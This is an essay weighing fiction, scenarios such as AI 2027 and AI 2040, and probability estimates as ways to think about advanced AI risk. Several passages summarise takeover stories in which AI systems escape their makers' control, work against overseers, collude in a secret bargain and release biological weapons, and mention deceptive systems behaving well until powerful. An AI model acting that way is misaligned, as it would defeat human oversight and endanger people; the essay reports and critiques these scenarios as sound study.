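August Cole and P.W. Singer, who write novels about future war, want stricter rules. *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction* (2020) sets out their approach, which they call "useful fiction" or FICINT, short for fictional intelligence. Any technology in the story must already exist or be in development. The story shouldn't look more than a generation or two ahead, and plans in it should go wrong as they do in real wars. Most importantly, writers must do research and cite it. Cole and Singer contrast this with a group of Hollywood writers whom the CIA invited to advise it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those writers knew nothing about al-Qaeda and came up with film plots but little insight into real terrorism.

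Fiction that follows these rules can show the practical problems that new technology creates. In Singer and Cole's novel *Burn-In*, an FBI agent has glasses that draw on face-recognition cameras everywhere, but the data doesn't connect well with the Washington police department's older equipment because the two agencies have different budgets and purchasing systems. Readers who have worked in government will probably find this more believable than a city in which all the robots work together.

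Cole and Singer's best-known book is *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel with research endnotes. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* summarises its opening, in which a post-Communist Chinese regime attacks the United States, partly by getting infected microchips into American weapons systems. Cole and Singer say that one American admiral stayed up late reading the novel, frightened because a scenario that touched his own programme had an endnote showing that they had not made it up. Another admiral said he would look into it, and the Navy eventually investigated to fix the weakness. The story caught the first admiral's attention, and the endnote gave him a reason to act and a source that others could check.

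Much of this work presents existing research rather than producing new findings. Cole and Singer compare it to hiding spinach in a child's fruit smoothie. When a US commission on cybersecurity worried that nobody would read its 182-page report, it opened the report with a story about a congressional staffer who has to write legislation after a huge cyberattack on Washington. The commission already had its recommendations, so the story didn't help to find them. Cole and Singer also have a commercial interest in the method, since they are managing partners of a company named Useful Fiction (Defense One, 2026).

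### Stories about AI takeover

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, followed a similar rule about existing technology in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). The story is about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes from harmless to unstoppable very quickly. Branwen uses only known kinds of neural network and known effects of making them larger, and an annotated version gives the research behind the jargon. According to *Clippy²*, a forum post about the story, an earlier accident in the story has already led governments to adopt safety rules, but research and competition continue.

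Gwern Branwen's short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" begins with a dull experiment, in which a researcher at a company called MoogleBook reruns some tests because a reviewer wants error bars. The resulting system reads online discussions of Clippy, a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips, concludes that it might be Clippy, and starts to behave accordingly. Branwen hopes to "stretch your imagination" and make the machine learning of 2022 look strange again. The story does this well because it answers people who think a takeover would need some unknown invention with a plot built on existing techniques. Its citations can show that those techniques exist, but not that they would work in a real system as they do in the plot.

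Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also put a story into their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Sable, an AI built by a fictional company, escapes its makers' control, gathers money and human helpers, and later releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is much easier to predict than the path, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can predict who will win but not the program's moves, so they don't offer the story as a forecast of the path. They give their arguments for the predicted outcome in the rest of the book, and the story makes those arguments concrete for readers who wonder how a program without hands could defeat anyone. A reader who finds the disease far-fetched has found a fault in only one path, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence could find another.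 Finding the disease convincing doesn't show that the arguments are right either.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a worldbuilding contest in 2022 to encourage happier stories. Entrants had to describe a plausible and attractive 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years. They also had to supply a timeline of the years leading up to it, answers to a set of questions, and short stories about a day in someone's life. Entrants had to describe a future that went fairly well, so their entries are not evidence that the real one will. The timeline was useful because it required entrants to say who did what to reach that future. Writing "in 2031 the major powers agreed to inspections" is harder when you also have to explain why they agreed.

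### How stories mislead

Yudkowsky had also written the best-known attack on reasoning from fiction. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people respond with *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a story, and reports that he first named it in a 2003 talk.

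An analyst who doesn't know whether an AI would be hostile can say there is a 30% chance, but a novelist has to make it hostile or friendly and then supply many other details with the same false certainty. Readers then remember the story much as they remember real events. People know that *Terminator* is fiction, yet they cite it in arguments as though it had happened and ask how to stop it from happening again. Yudkowsky thinks the worst damage is that we let other people's imaginations replace our own. Someone who starts from *Terminator* and adjusts it will probably end up with a less hostile robot army, and may never consider an AI that has no army and doesn't hate anyone.

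The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem, "good-story bias", in his 2002 paper on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. We judge a future plausible partly because it feels familiar, and what feels familiar depends on the films and novels we know, whose writers choose events that make good stories. A film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning would be short and leave its heroes with nothing to do. Bostrom points out that hardly anyone makes such films, although this outcome may be much more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat the robots.

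Writers' preference for drama could make dramatic outcomes far more common in stories about AI than among the ways AI could turn out. Suppose that 10% of those ways are dramatic, and that writers are 50 times as likely to choose any one of these as a dull one. Then dramatic outcomes will fill 0.1 × 50 ÷ (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1), or about 85%, of the stories. Someone who unconsciously treats stories as a sample of the future will be badly wrong about how common dramatic outcomes are, and reading more stories won't help, because the same preference shaped them all. Readers could correct for this preference if they knew how strong it was, but nobody has that figure.

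Defenders of fiction are only partly right when they reply that their method is more disciplined than Hollywood's. Johnson says that the darker the problem, the better the story. Cole and Singer's cardinal rule of storytelling is to get the reader to the end, which calls for a worthy adversary and an emotional payoff. Their rules about technology exclude magic weapons but don't make the events more typical. For example, a story in which tedious diplomacy prevents a war would satisfy every rule about research but make a poor thriller.

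### Which uses survive

A better reply is that exploration doesn't need a representative sample. Someone looking for gaps in a plan wants to find as many as possible, and a bias towards disaster can even help. A story suggests a possible problem, and other evidence has to show whether it is real. With the port story, Cisco could test whether a small supplier's account really gives access to a port. An endnote in *Ghost Fleet* led naval officers to look for a real weakness. Similarly, Branwen's story could lead a laboratory to test whether a model's behaviour changes after it reads about rogue AI, and the result would count as evidence regardless of the story's quality.

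Good-story bias limits this use. Writers tend to miss dangers that are slow, boring or spread among many small causes, so a planner who relies on their stories will have an incomplete list of dangers. A writer who asks about homeowners' associations will find duller and probably more realistic problems than one who asks about killer robots. Having several writers, as Eschrich and colleagues recommend, makes it less likely that they all start from the same picture, but it doesn't remove the preference for a good story that all writers share.

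If nobody wrote new stories about AI, people would still be influenced by the old ones. Yudkowsky complains that they come to the subject with *Terminator* already in mind. In *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*, Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert (2026) argue that the more powerful fictions are in white papers, roadmaps and investment pitches, where people treat claims about things that don't exist as facts. Readers of *Ghost Fleet*, by contrast, know that it is a novel. The paper's examples of fictions include AGI, superintelligence and nuclear fusion, so calling a technology a fiction in this sense doesn't show that nobody can build it. Whether it can be built is a question for exploratory engineers.

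In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) offer another way to avoid the objections. They simulate a future technology, assign people to different versions of it and measure what they think and do. Because the responses are real, researchers can generalise from them with the usual precautions, even though the future is invented. They admit that the validity problems are serious. A volunteer who knows that the future is a simulation may not behave like someone who has to live in it. Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only how people respond to a machine, not whether the machine will exist or how it will behave.

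Fiction can't supply a probability or a date, and it can't show that real AI systems will resemble the ones in the story. But some of its defenders think demands for plausibility go too far. Andrew Merrie, who wrote science fiction about the high seas for the Radical Ocean Futures project, says in Walton's *Adventures in Science Fiction Prototyping* that people often call an idea implausible to shut down a discussion. One of his stories is written as an obituary for the head of a giant fishing company, whom his modelling colleagues would have had to reduce to a variable. His collaborator Pat Keys, who builds models himself, warns that the oceans may change faster than modellers can add new data.

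Polina Levontin, a fisheries modeller who took part in the same conversation, offered some evidence for the other side. She said that fisheries managed with existing models tend to be stable or recovering, and that the species in trouble tend to be those nobody has modelled. This may be partly because valuable fish get both models and protection. Still, where there are enough data for a model, a fishery manager would be unwise to base catch limits on a story instead. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, so stories are more useful for finding questions about it, but there are fewer ways to check the answers.

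## The case for combining story and calculation

Some researchers try to make a story easier to check by calculating each of its steps. To write the plot, they have to say who acts next and why, and they use arithmetic to check whether there is enough money, electricity or time. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and become superintelligent around the end of 2027.

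A single line of the plot can imply engineering requirements that readers can calculate. OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, 200 times the figure given for GPT-4. An H100, a common AI chip when the scenario came out, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and a large training run might get 40% of that. A million of these chips would perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second and finish in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A reader who doubts that a company could buy that many chips, or find that much power, can dispute that specific line of the plot.

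### How five people wrote AI 2027

Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) traces the project to a simpler attempt, a 2021 blog post in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described what he expected in AI over the next five years. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to AGI, but lost his nerve and stopped at 2026.

Five people wrote AI 2027. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. Starting over makes sense for a chain of events, because writers who have reached the end know which early facts mattered and which they had left vague.

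AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems and decide what to do next. A player may make a move that nobody on the team would have thought of. But a volunteer playing the Chinese leadership may know little about how it makes decisions, so a surprising move is a reason to investigate a possibility rather than evidence that it will happen. More than 100 people commented on the drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

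The calculations are mostly in five research supplements, which cover computing power, when AI could automate coding, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems might acquire, and the security of AI companies. Alexander, a popular blogger, then rewrote the scenario to make it readable, and his co-authors credit him with the fun parts of the story.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also used outside experts and several rounds of comment for its AI scenarios, and asked other scenario teams, including AI 2027's, for informal feedback. But it began with a systematic framework for building a set of scenarios, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-authors began with the present and kept asking what would happen next.

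AI 2027 has two endings, and they deserve different amounts of trust. The team wrote the "race" ending first, following their guesses without aiming for any particular outcome, and it finished with everyone dead. They then wrote the "slowdown" ending, which went through several versions, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They say that neither ending is a recommendation and that their goal is predictive accuracy. The year 2027 was their single most likely date, not their median, and they have revised their dates since. Most recently, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned to 2027 for AI that can replace a company's human researchers.

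### What the plot adds to the numbers

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027. They still think it is worth trying, for the same reason that the American military games out a war over Taiwan. Having to describe the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and changed their minds about how likely some events were. Concrete predictions also let people check years later who was right.

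One such connection is between computer security and safety. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, which helps China stay only a couple of months behind. Later, OpenBrain's overseers see evidence that their newest system is working against them and have to decide whether to stop using it. With China so close, stopping would risk losing the lead. A security specialist might have treated the theft as a loss of property, and a safety researcher might have treated the untrustworthy system as a technical problem, but in the story the theft makes the safety problem harder to solve. A reader can accept this connection without believing any of the story's dates.

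How much harder depends on the size of the lead, which can be given as a number. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Qubit, reports that Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its own AI research would be and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead. A show of hands is a poor measurement, but it replaces the familiar complaint that competition makes companies careless with a more specific claim, that the leader will spend about one month on safety.

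The supplements also let critics read and dispute the equations behind the story, which readers of a novel can't do. The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), calls the main text a short story and spends most of a very long article on the model behind its dates. Eli Lifland, the team's main forecaster, agreed with some of the points and promised changes, and an updated model released that June had already improved on others. Titotal thinks most of the objections still stand.

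A plot made of likely steps has its own bias, however. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". It contains no major terrorist attack, no invasion of Taiwan and no company head exposed as a criminal, because each is unlikely in any given month and including one would make the story less probable. Yet at least one such shock is very likely. If 20 possible shocks each had an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. MIRI adds that shocks can slow AI down more than they can speed it up, and so puts the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the most likely single story but around 2030 or 2031 in the median one. Kokotajlo and his co-authors know this, but they would need many versions of the story to fix it, since adding one arbitrary war wouldn't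 be enough. Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, complains that they give no probabilities for any other versions.

### The Age of Em has no plot

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) combines engineering with social detail in another way. Hanson assumes that whole brain emulation succeeds before anyone builds AGI by other means. He then applies standard results from economics and other fields to a world full of running emulations, which he calls ems.

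Hanson's argument about wages shows how he reasons. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and an employer will pay it $5 (the figures are invented). Anyone who can copy a willing em makes $4 an hour from the copy, so people keep copying until competition brings the wage close to $1. Hanson concludes that most ems will earn barely enough to pay for their own hardware, and that nearly all of them will be copies of a small number of very productive people. Since factories can make computers much faster than parents can raise children, he expects the economy to double about every month. He also covers em cities, friendships, law, religion and love, but he describes typical ems rather than individual characters like Mrs. Brown.

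Hanson's book has no characters and hardly any sequence of events. This makes it harder to remember than AI 2027, but an error in one part is less likely to undermine the rest. In AI 2027, the events of October depend on the events of September. Hanson's conclusions mostly depend on a single premise rather than on each other, so a reader can reject his chapter on religion and keep the one on wages. But if that premise fails because nobody can turn brain images into a running model, the step Sandberg said was missing, the whole book describes a world that will not exist.

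Hanson puts the chance that events will match his scenario exactly at well below one in a thousand, but expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures in which his main assumptions hold. That is a sensible way to describe a detailed scenario, since people can learn from it without an exact match. But he doesn't explain how the world gets from today to the age of ems, so the book offers little to a policymaker deciding what to do next year. AI 2027, by contrast, is mostly about the transition.

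### From prediction to recommendation

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*. Its subtitle is "Plan A" because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the plot, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The rules mostly govern what people may do with giant clusters of chips, but they also require AI researchers to publish their methods. The team considers all this plausible enough to aim for.

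The form is much the same as before. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a year-by-year wish list with more than a dozen supplements. But AI 2040 does not forecast a treaty, so if none exists in 2030, it will not have failed as a forecast. It can still be wrong about whether inspectors could find a hidden cluster, whether either government would gain by cheating, and what would happen if the deal collapsed. The plot helps with these questions because the steps of a plan have to work in order. A list of good policies can include inspections without anyone asking who trains the inspectors before the treaty takes effect.

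Although the work is presented as a recommendation, its plan still depends on predictions, including that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal and how fast the economy would grow under the deal. Critics have challenged predictions like these in both scenarios.

### Could an AI tile the prairies by 2030?

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who also writes science fiction, objects that these stories contain too little physics. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), he complains that their writers spend tens of thousands of words on how a superintelligence comes to have the wrong goals, then have it kill everyone in "two or three vague paragraphs". He is willing to assume that superintelligence is possible, but he wants the stories to show how it would move the necessary material around the world and prepare a simultaneous global attack without anyone noticing.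 In effect, he is asking for more exploratory engineering in the part of the story where AI 2027 has the least.

In the race ending, a system called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels in the early months of 2030. It then decides that people are too much of an obstacle and releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed in major cities. It triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

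The growth figures for automated industry allow a test of the building work. Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027 and humanity dies in mid-2030, leaving two and a half years for the work. A modest reading of "tiling" is a million square kilometres of solar panels, about the area of Egypt. By 2025 the world had installed about 2.5 terawatts of panels, covering around 12,500 square kilometres. If Consensus-1 started with an industry that had already produced that much, it would need to expand that industry 80-fold, which is 6.3 doublings.

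If industry doubles once a year, as Binder and Forethought calculate for fully automated production with roughly present-day technology, the job takes until 2034. To finish by mid-2030, industry would have to double about every five months. Epoch AI describes Binder's minimal solar system as doubling within weeks, which would allow that pace, but only in an economy that already has plenty of robots. Freight doesn't change the timing much on ordinary ground, because Binder's tables include what industries spend on transport. But the tables describe a country with ports and motorways, so they would be a poor guide to building on an icecap.

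Kaveh therefore has a good case against the date and a much weaker one for "probably ever". A four-year delay would make the forecast wrong but wouldn't save anyone. The more important date is when Consensus-1 could survive without people. For that it needs an industry that can replace every part of itself, including the advanced chips that the AI runs on, but the industry could perhaps be quite small and wouldn't have to tile the prairies. None of the five supplements to AI 2027 estimates when robots could sustain such an industry.

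His point about detection applies to only part of the plot. Consensus-1 has to hide its biological weapons, but it builds its factories openly, and governments have welcomed them because they bring wealth and military strength. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, disputes the same step on different grounds in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He says that the scenario gives humanity technologies far beyond today's, and he thinks that if defenders have them as well as attackers, killing everyone with germs is far from certain. AI 2027 does answer this objection, because the American and Chinese AI systems have by then struck a secret bargain and built Consensus-1 together, so the defenders' best systems are working for the attacker. If that is right, a challenge to the ending has to address the bargain, which happens earlier and which freight calculations can't help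 assess.

Kaveh also rejects the comparison with chess, in which a stronger player will win even if nobody can say how. Chess players begin with equal pieces. A grandmaster who starts with only a king and two pawns can lose to a beginner, and an AI with no factories or hands of its own starts in a similar position. But the comparison becomes fairer with every factory that people let the AI run, so Yudkowsky and Soares still can't skip the growth calculation. Nor does the AI's weak starting position allow Kaveh to dismiss what it might do after ten years of growth.

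### Does one absurd premise sink the rest?

In *Superintelligence soon*, James Pethokoukis (2026), an economics writer who favours rapid growth and technological progress, argues that if a key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd. He adapts this from a legal doctrine that allows a jury to disregard everything a witness said if the witness lied about one material fact. He finds the economic argument in AI 2040 weak even if one accepts its technological argument, which makes him doubt the worldbuilding and the policies based on it.

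In AI 2040, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. At the 3% a year that economists are used to, it would grow by about a third over the decade. Even so, the scenario's growth is slower than the yearly doubling Binder calculates, and the AI Futures Project says its economic model would show even more growth if the treaty didn't limit robots and AI.

Energy is a harder test. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, so an economy 200 times larger would need 4,000 terawatts if it used the same energy per unit of output. Solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre, day and night, would have to cover 100 million square kilometres, or two-thirds of the Earth's land. If each unit of output took a tenth of the energy, the panels would still cover slightly more than the Sahara. That saving is conceivable, since much of the growth could come from better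 medicine or software, which needn't use much more power. The 200-fold figure is extraordinary and depends on savings like this, but it isn't absurd on its face.

Even if the growth forecast is absurd, how much of the scenario fails with it depends on which parts rely on it. If output grew only fivefold, the payments that the plan promises to every citizen would shrink, but two governments afraid of superintelligence would have the same reason to inspect each other's chips. If AI systems turned out to be unable to replace most workers, the growth would disappear, and so would much of the reason for the treaty. Pethokoukis's rule suits a witness because the jury can't look inside the witness's head. Readers can check many of a scenario's steps separately, and applying his rule to those steps would mean discarding good work. He has a point where readers have to rely on the authors' judgement,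 such as about how a president would behave in 2029, because a bad mistake elsewhere is evidence about that judgement.

### Careful beginnings, loose endings

The method's main weakness is that careful early steps can lead readers to trust later ones that have much less support. Suppose a scenario has ten steps (the figures are again invented). Each of the first six has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, and each of the last four has a 50% chance. The whole sequence has a probability of 0.9⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 3%. A reader who checks the first six and assumes the last four are just as likely will estimate 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which is more than ten times too high.

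AI 2027 invites this mistake. The early entries extend measured trends in chips and training runs, and have dense notes. The takeover rests on guesses about what a superintelligence would want and could do, but it has the same kind of dated heading and equally exact numbers, such as a dozen weapons and three months of expansion. Alexander's rewriting probably makes the problem worse, because a good storyteller keeps the ending as vivid as the opening, while a technical report gets vaguer as its evidence runs out. Errors in early assumptions also grow over time. Over two and a half years, an industry that doubles every three months expands about 1,000-fold, and one that doubles every six months expands 32-fold, so a twofold error in the doubling time becomes a roughly 32-fold error in the industry's final size.

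AI 2027 warns readers, at the start of 2027 in the story, that its forecast up to that point is much better grounded than what follows, because AI has begun to speed up AI research and the old trends no longer hold. Readers can easily forget a single warning by the last page, and stating a level of confidence beside each step would help more. The low probability of the complete story also shouldn't reassure anyone too much. Qubit reports that members of the team put the chance of misaligned AI causing human extinction at 10 to 30%, which can easily exceed the probability of one particular route to it.

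AI 2040 has more calculation behind its later years, including the economic model, but one of its most doubtful steps comes early. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the plan seems to need political leaders to adopt the AI safety community's view of the problem by about 2028. They would have to believe in a race to superintelligence and treat it as inseparable from relations with China. The reader also asked why no branch has the American government simply take over the AI companies, which it has some legal power to do and which might be popular. Supplements on chips or robots can't show how likely leaders are to adopt this view or the government is to take over the companies. The reader suggested that if the politics can't be calculated, AI 2040 could at least list the political assumptions on which the plan relies.

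## The case against relying on either method

Some critics would object to both methods even with a longer list of assumptions. They think nobody knows enough about advanced AI to estimate the probability of its dangers or write a trustworthy scenario, and that trying can do harm because governments may act on the result. They would rather prepare society for many kinds of trouble, open the speculation to public scrutiny, or watch how people behave in simulated futures.

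### Where could a probability of extinction come from?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people have forgotten to ask for evidence behind probabilities about AI, as they would if two strangers announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and that none of these can justify a probability of human extinction.

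Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases because using a different set of accident records might change the estimate by 20% or so, which they can tolerate. People have tried to do the same for AI using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of one, which are the main unknowns.

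A theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computing a human brain does and assume that AGI will need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the asteroid estimates, and it doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI.

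That leaves judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with special skill and training in forecasting, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

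The organisers paid participants to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor say the participants' written reasons contain the same sort of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI accidentally killing us by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record would show which forecaster to believe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If they answer separate sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, this habit changes only one answer in a hundred, and only slightly. Under a common scoring rule, it worsens the second forecaster's average score by roughly 0.01², or 0.0001, a difference that luck can easily hide. Narayanan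 and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to tell the two apart with 95% confidence, and conclude that nobody can detect systematic exaggeration of rare dangers.

An examiner can test whether a forecaster overestimates tiny probabilities by asking about many rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, about three should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred such questions would therefore be enough to cast doubt on the forecaster's estimates. But being good at judging floods and bank failures doesn't show that someone can judge superintelligence, so the lack of similar past cases is the more serious problem.

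Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction estimates to restrict what people may do, because they think a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't want forecasters to stop, and they accept forecasts of milestones, such as AI's economic effects, which can be checked often enough to test forecasters' accuracy. Extinction estimates may also convey little. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, about a thousand times the probability Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

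A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a claim about probability and is no better supported by past cases. The reader agreed that policies should do good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do good if it is high.

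Governments don't always need a precise figure, either. A doctoral researcher who commented on Marcus's newsletter would start with the decision and ask how high the risk has to be to change it. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting at any risk above 0.1%. Both medians from the tournament exceed that threshold. If the threshold is 1%, only one does, and it matters a great deal whether either median has any basis.

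### Resilience instead of prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for trouble without first agreeing on how likely it is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a powerful tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can control without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and their customers have to change how they work. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

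Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to catch dangerous systems early because adoption will be slow. If someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone gives it an important job. But a deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for, partly with the help of other AI systems. People who expect superintelligence reply that it would defeat the tests.

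Resilience is the capacity to absorb harm and keep working. A government can build it by screening orders for synthetic biology materials, paying people to find security flaws in hospital systems, or protecting whistleblowers. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer them to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who shares its view of jobs but not of safety. The paper concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for AI's slow adoption. But it argues that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions will gain little time unless governments keep tightening them. It also admits that the US government has done little to build resilience, which takes legislation,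 money and cooperation between many agencies.

### The future nobody describes

This advice still depends on a picture of the future, only part of which is written down. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, give no probabilities, and say they do not know what comes afterwards. They compare looking further ahead to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, summarise working life with advanced AI as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." But about half the probability lies on the faster side of the median, where most of the catastrophes would be. Readers who get no description of that half will probably imagine something like the present with better software, and nobody will check that picture because it isn't written down.

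The gap matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three to help whatever happens. The fourth includes letting companies release models for anyone to download, which they say could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies.

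Suppose, with invented figures, that open release brings a benefit of 1 if AI stays normal and a loss of 99 if superintelligence arrives. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance of superintelligence is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because the costs and benefits are as uncertain as the probability. That's a good reason to distrust the result, but a government that allows the release is still betting that the danger is small. Their principle about freedom determines who has to make the case for a restriction, but it doesn't reduce the harm if the people who failed to make that case were right.

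Policymakers who accept only observed harms as evidence also give no weight to an unprecedented harm until it happens. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and several members of Congress from California opposed a state AI safety bill because it addressed harms that nobody had observed.

Other critics dispute the view that AI is a normal technology. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become capable enough to overturn any claim about what it can't do. This argument relies on the team's own forecasts, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who distrusts them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues, without relying on a timeline, that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Its author nevertheless thinks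 Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy.

### Who gains from the story?

Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, distrusts both the stories told about AI and the people who tell them. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), he argues that talk of superintelligence helps the AI industry even when it is meant as a warning. Leading companies say that AGI could be dangerous and that some competitors can't or won't build it safely, so only prominent companies with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it. Such a rule would protect them from competition while letting them keep their own work secret. Grba also says that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy countries, and that much of the field's money comes from technology fortunes. He reports that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave about $413 million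 in grants for studying AI risks between 2012 and 2024.

Grba thinks science fiction can supply useful metaphors but not foresight, because its writers produce drama for a mass audience. He also worries that the genre leads engineers to pursue pointless or dangerous goals. Bostrom has discussed preventing catastrophic inventions by making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, which AI and state officers would monitor. Grba worries that such a proposal could inspire an authoritarian government.

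He wants people from many disciplines and social groups to examine these speculations before they influence policy, without neglecting the harms AI already causes. He admits that his suggestions are generic.

A storyteller's interests are a good reason to check the story, but they can't show that it's false. AI companies also gain when people believe that AI needs no drastic regulation, so anyone who judges claims by who profits would have to distrust the normal technology view too. Grba also argues that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to measure an AI's level reliably, which is a fair complaint against anyone who predicts when superintelligence will arrive. He further objects that software with a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. This doesn't address the usual argument, which is that an AI would seek power as a means to some other goal, such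 as making paperclips.

Public scrutiny also requires detailed scenarios. A citizens' panel can't question how a company might lose control of its AI, or how a treaty might fail, until somebody describes it in enough detail for the panel to criticize.

### Experiments in a simulated future

Rahwan and colleagues propose experiments that compare groups of volunteers who encounter different versions of a simulated technology. The simulation can be a paragraph of text, a mock app or a virtual reality scene. In one study, volunteers worked for a robot boss that blinked and moved its neck by itself, while hidden experimenters made its decisions.

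Their main example is the Moral Machine, which showed people a self-driving car that could not avoid a crash and asked whom it should spare. Each dilemma varied several things at once, such as the number of people in danger and whether they were passengers. The researchers compared answers across dilemmas to estimate how much each feature mattered. People around the world made more than 40 million decisions, and their priorities differed between cultures. An earlier study, which used written descriptions, found that people wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible but preferred to buy one that put its own passengers first. A regulator would want to know this before requiring every car to minimise deaths.

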